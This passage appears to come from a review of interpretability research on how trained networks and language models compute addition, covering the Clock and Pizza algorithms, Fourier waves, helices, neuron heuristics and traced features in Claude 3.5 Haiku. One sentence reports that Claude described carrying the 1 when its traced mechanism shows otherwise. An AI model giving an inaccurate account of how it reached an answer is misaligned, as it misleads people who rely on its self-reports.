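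Few trained networks have been explained as completely as the one with p = 113. It relied on five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A formula with these five cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's logits, and replacing the logits with the formula's output lowered the error on unseen pairs. The network did no better than chance when the five frequencies were removed, and removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Nanda and colleagues also found the sines and cosines of a + b in the MLP, along the directions that the output matrices use to compute the logits.

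### The same circle, another algorithm

However, a network can arrange numbers in a circle without using this algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, and both arranged their numbers in circles. The one with ordinary attention used the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. The other, which had constant attention weights, learned a different method, the Pizza.

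The Clock has to multiply a function of a by a function of b, which attention makes possible because its weights can depend on one input while its values depend on the other. The Pizza begins by averaging the two number vectors:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The average lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line it is on, or which pair of opposite slices of the pizza. This takes an absolute value instead of a multiplication, and an MLP can compute absolute values easily. But the distance from the centre depends on a − b, and that dependence carries over into the scores:

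- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Modulo 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. With k = 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in all three cases, whereas the Pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively. When two numbers lie almost opposite each other on the circle, their average is near the centre and the slices are hard to tell apart. The network uses several circles, which reduces this problem because different pairs are opposite on each one. The Pizza network's accuracy was 33 percent with only one circle kept and 91 percent with three.

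To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues grouped the inputs by a − b. They averaged the within-group standard deviations of the correct answer's logit and divided by the standard deviation over all inputs. This ratio, which they call distance irrelevance, is 0 if a − b fully determines the logit and close to 1 if a − b makes no difference. It was 0.85 for the Clock network and 0.17 for the Pizza network. They also compared the gradients of a logit with respect to the two number vectors. The Pizza algorithm averages the vectors, which treats both numbers alike, so its gradients should match. The cosine similarity of the gradients was 0.99 for the Pizza network and 0.33 for the Clock network.

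As attention strength or network width changed gradually, networks switched abruptly between the two algorithms, and some used neither. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which looks for a common description of all these solutions, notes that even the number of circles varies. One-layer networks without attention learned about p/2 frequencies, which is every distinct frequency, while one-layer transformers learned far fewer. Finding a circle of numbers in a language model therefore doesn't show which algorithm the model uses.

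### Rough size and last digit in GPT-2-XL

The last digit of a sum repeats with a period of 10, even though ordinary addition doesn't wrap around. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, after fine-tuning it to add numbers up to 260. The model answered 99.7 percent of new problems correctly. When the researchers converted the output of each component into logits for the numbers from 0 to 520, the logits rose and fell in waves. Waves with short periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 favoured numbers with the right remainder, such as all even numbers when the sum was even, while waves with long periods favoured numbers of roughly the right size.

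For 15 + 93, slow waves that peak around 108 and fast waves that peak at numbers ending in 8 are together enough to select 108. Slow waves alone would not be enough, because a wave with a period in the hundreds is almost flat at its peak and hardly separates 108 from 109.

Zhou and colleagues filtered these waves out of the components' outputs to test whether the model needs them. In the table, slow waves are those with periods longer than about 10, and the rest are fast.

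| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The mistakes fit the explanation. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit stayed right. Without fast waves in attention, it was off by less than 6.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly approximate the answer's size, while attention mainly computes remainders. The filtering results support the claim about MLPs better than the claim about attention. Removing fast waves lowers accuracy by 21 points when done in attention and 2 points in the MLPs, but by 73 points in both together, so the MLPs can evidently supply much of the remainder when attention doesn't. Filtering shows that the model needs the waves in its outputs, but it doesn't show how the model works out their positions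 from the two inputs.

### When training from scratch removes the waves

Zhou and colleagues also trained the same architecture on addition alone, starting from random weights. It reached 94.4 percent accuracy and showed no fast waves in its token vectors or its components' outputs. Many of its answers were off by one, as expected from a network that only approximates the sum. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54 percent accuracy when trained from scratch. When it was trained with fixed number vectors from a pretrained model, it reached 100 percent in all five runs.

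Here, as with the gate in label lookup, the pretrained model has a structure that the network trained on a single task lacks. Task design partly explains why Nanda and colleagues' network developed circles and this one did not. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same researchers, compares addition problems whose numbers fit in one token with problems whose numbers take several. When numbers take several tokens, the model has to compute each output token as a sum modulo 1,000, and circles develop. When they fit in one token, other strategies also work, and whether circles develop depends on the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. Zhou and colleagues' task is the single-token case, because GPT-2 represents every number in it as one token.

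Fine-tuning on addition could have created the mechanism in GPT-2-XL. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-J and Phi-2 without further training, giving them four solved examples in the prompt, and found similar waves in their outputs. They could study only the answers of the instruction-tuned models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2. All the wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were off by a multiple of 10, as were 87 percent of PaLM-2's. This is weak evidence of periodic features, because forgetting a carry in column addition produces the same kind of error, such as 36 + 59 = 85 instead of 95.

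### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at how models represent the inputs. They used GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, without fine-tuning, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 81, 77 and 98 percent correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the residual stream at a number a as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …],

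with one pair of waves for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix fitted to the activations. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix.

The linear coordinate is essential for larger sums. All four periods divide 100, so 8 and 108 have the same position on every circle and differ only in their linear coordinate. A Clock with these periods can't by itself distinguish 8 from 108 as the answer to 15 + 93.

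To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number with the fitted point for a, and measured how much the logit of a + b rose. The table gives the result for the best layer.

| What replaces the activation | Rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The actual activation for a | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
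| The nine directions of greatest variation | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix reproduces 86 percent of the full effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit anything. Removing the helix's dimensions did about as much damage as removing the whole activation. Together, these results are good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix as an input to addition. On three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the directions of greatest variation, so the model probably stores more about numbers than the helix contains.

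The claim that the models then use the Clock is less certain. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the final token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert that helix into logits. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept 1 percent of the MLP neurons and set the others to their averages, the model still got 80 percent of the prompts right. Approximating the inputs to these neurons with waves in a, b and a + b preserved about three quarters of the performance that the actual inputs gave.

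Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the helices for a and b into one for a + b. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities for this step, and they acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods it uses. Their main argument for the Clock is that all three models have a helix for a + b at the final token. But a Pizza also ends with the sine and cosine of a + b, and so could a lookup table, if the model writes the answer in the same format as its other numbers. The helix for a + b also explains less of the behaviour in Llama than in the other two models, although Llama is the best of the three at addition.

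### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion. They studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, and covered all four arithmetic operations. In Llama-3-8B, a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs had an average faithfulness of 0.96. In the second half of the layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to produce correct answers.

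Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. On "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or when one input falls within a certain range. Each neuron adds a little to the logit of 158, directly or through later layers, and together they make it the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination a bag of heuristics.

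They sorted 91 percent of the important neurons into such types. They assigned a neuron to a type if the prompts that most activated it overlapped by more than 60 percent with the expected ones, which is a loose standard when there are many patterns to choose from. The ablations are stronger evidence. Zeroing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy, initially about 95 percent, by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fit the type and by less on other prompts. When they instead removed neurons from all the types that fit a particular prompt, accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons of other types. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to near zero at every training stage they tested.

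The account explains mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected wrong answers when too few neurons matched the prompt, but the wrongly answered prompts had more matching neurons on average. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was only slightly lower on these prompts. Nikankin and colleagues also note that the types are ones a person would recognise, and that models with a separate token for each digit may add differently.

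### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model trained to follow instructions. They trained a substitute for its MLPs, made of millions of features with only a few active at once, and followed the influence of these features on particular prompts. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer, with features for "about 36 plus about 60" leading to "about 92". Another path finds the last digit, with a feature for a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 leading to "ends in 5". Together, these results determine the answer, because 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

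The last-digit feature was also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal, it helped predict the year of publication, 1995, apparently because the volume number counts years from 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is direct causal evidence, though from one example. The substitute MLPs are only approximate, and the method doesn't explain how attention heads select the numbers to add.

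The researchers found the same set of features when they asked Claude to add 36 and 59 in a conversation, so the mechanism isn't limited to bare sums. When asked how it had got its answer, Claude described carrying the 1, which doesn't match either path. The researchers didn't trace addition in the model before instruction tuning, so their results don't show whether tuning changed the mechanism.

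### Whether the accounts conflict

Claude computes a sum's approximate size and last digit separately, which closely resembles the slow and fast waves that Zhou and colleagues describe. Neither account needs a variable for the carry, because the approximate path includes the carry's effect on the tens. If Llama adds this way too, that could explain why a carry variable matched poorly in the MIB benchmark.

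Many of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics are also compatible with the helix. If a neuron's input is a wave with period 10 in a + b, and the neuron is active only near the wave's peak, it responds to sums with certain last digits. A plot of its activation against a and b looks like a heuristic, while a Fourier analysis of its input finds a period of 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features contribute but consider them only one of several kinds of feature. A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 would need a combination of waves with long periods, and some of Claude's features, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, aren't naturally described as waves.

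*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) connects the two descriptions in Llama. The neurons important for addition fall into groups by period, and each group writes to the plane of activations that holds the waves of that period. Directions learned from plain addition also steered the model's answers on tasks about cyclic concepts, such as months and hours. A small network trained to add months would use circles that close after 12 steps. Llama seems to use base-10 addition instead, so it doesn't reproduce the small network's solution even on tasks that wrap around.

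Other evidence is harder to reconcile with an approximate path. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites work by Baeumel and colleagues in which models used separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when a three-digit number was a single token. A circuit that produces the exact tens digit must handle the carry, whereas an approximate path has no separate step for it. The two mechanisms could exist in the same model or in different ones.

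The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how a model stores numbers, and Nikankin and colleagues describe the neurons that act on them, so both descriptions can be true. But Kantamneni and Tegmark also claim that the model adds angles, as in the Clock algorithm. The model could instead have memorised facts such as "6 plus 9 ends in 5", and nobody has yet shown which of these happens inside the MLPs.

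### Whether shared periods mean a shared algorithm

Periodic number vectors are too common to settle this. Fu and colleagues found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, including some that aren't transformers, and in word vectors that predate large language models. The same periods appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, which involves no model.

Fu and colleagues also show that a strong wave need not be usable. A wave of period 10 in the number vectors means that, when numbers are grouped by last digit, the ten groups have different averages. A linear classifier can still fail to separate the groups if the numbers within each one are too spread out. They prove that the wave is necessary but not sufficient for such a classifier to work. They then trained networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text. The last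 digit could be read from the transformer's number vectors with a score of 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored no better than chance, although its wave of period 10 was stronger.

Replacing every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to how often each number occurs, preserved the transformer's waves but reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. The waves can therefore come from word counts alone, while a usable last digit requires numbers to appear in meaningful contexts. These results concern the vectors that enter the first layer, so they don't undermine the results of filtering in GPT-2-XL or helix patching in GPT-J, which show that those models use periodic information. But they mean that finding the same periods in two models is weak evidence that both add in the same way.

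Language models also use different periods from the small networks. The frequencies Nanda and colleagues found have no special relation to the modulus, 113, while language models share periods that match the decimal system.

Zhong and colleagues' test could help identify the algorithm a language model uses for addition. The Pizza multiplies each wave of period T by |cos(π(a − b)/T)|. For 22 + 17, the difference is 5, so the waves of periods 10 and 2 vanish. The wave of period 5 remains, but it gives the correct answer, 39, the same score as 34 and 44. For 20 + 19, which has the same sum, the wave of period 10 keeps 95 percent of its strength. If a model relied on the Pizza, the gap between its logits for 39 and 44 should therefore be much larger for 20 + 19 than for 22 + 17. If it relied on the Clock, the gap should be the same for both. A memorised table could favour some digit pairs over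 others, but there is no reason to expect that pattern to follow the cosine of their difference. The test requires only the model's logits on a few thousand sums, chosen so that round numbers don't dominate any one difference, and it would work equally well on a base model and its instruction-tuned version.
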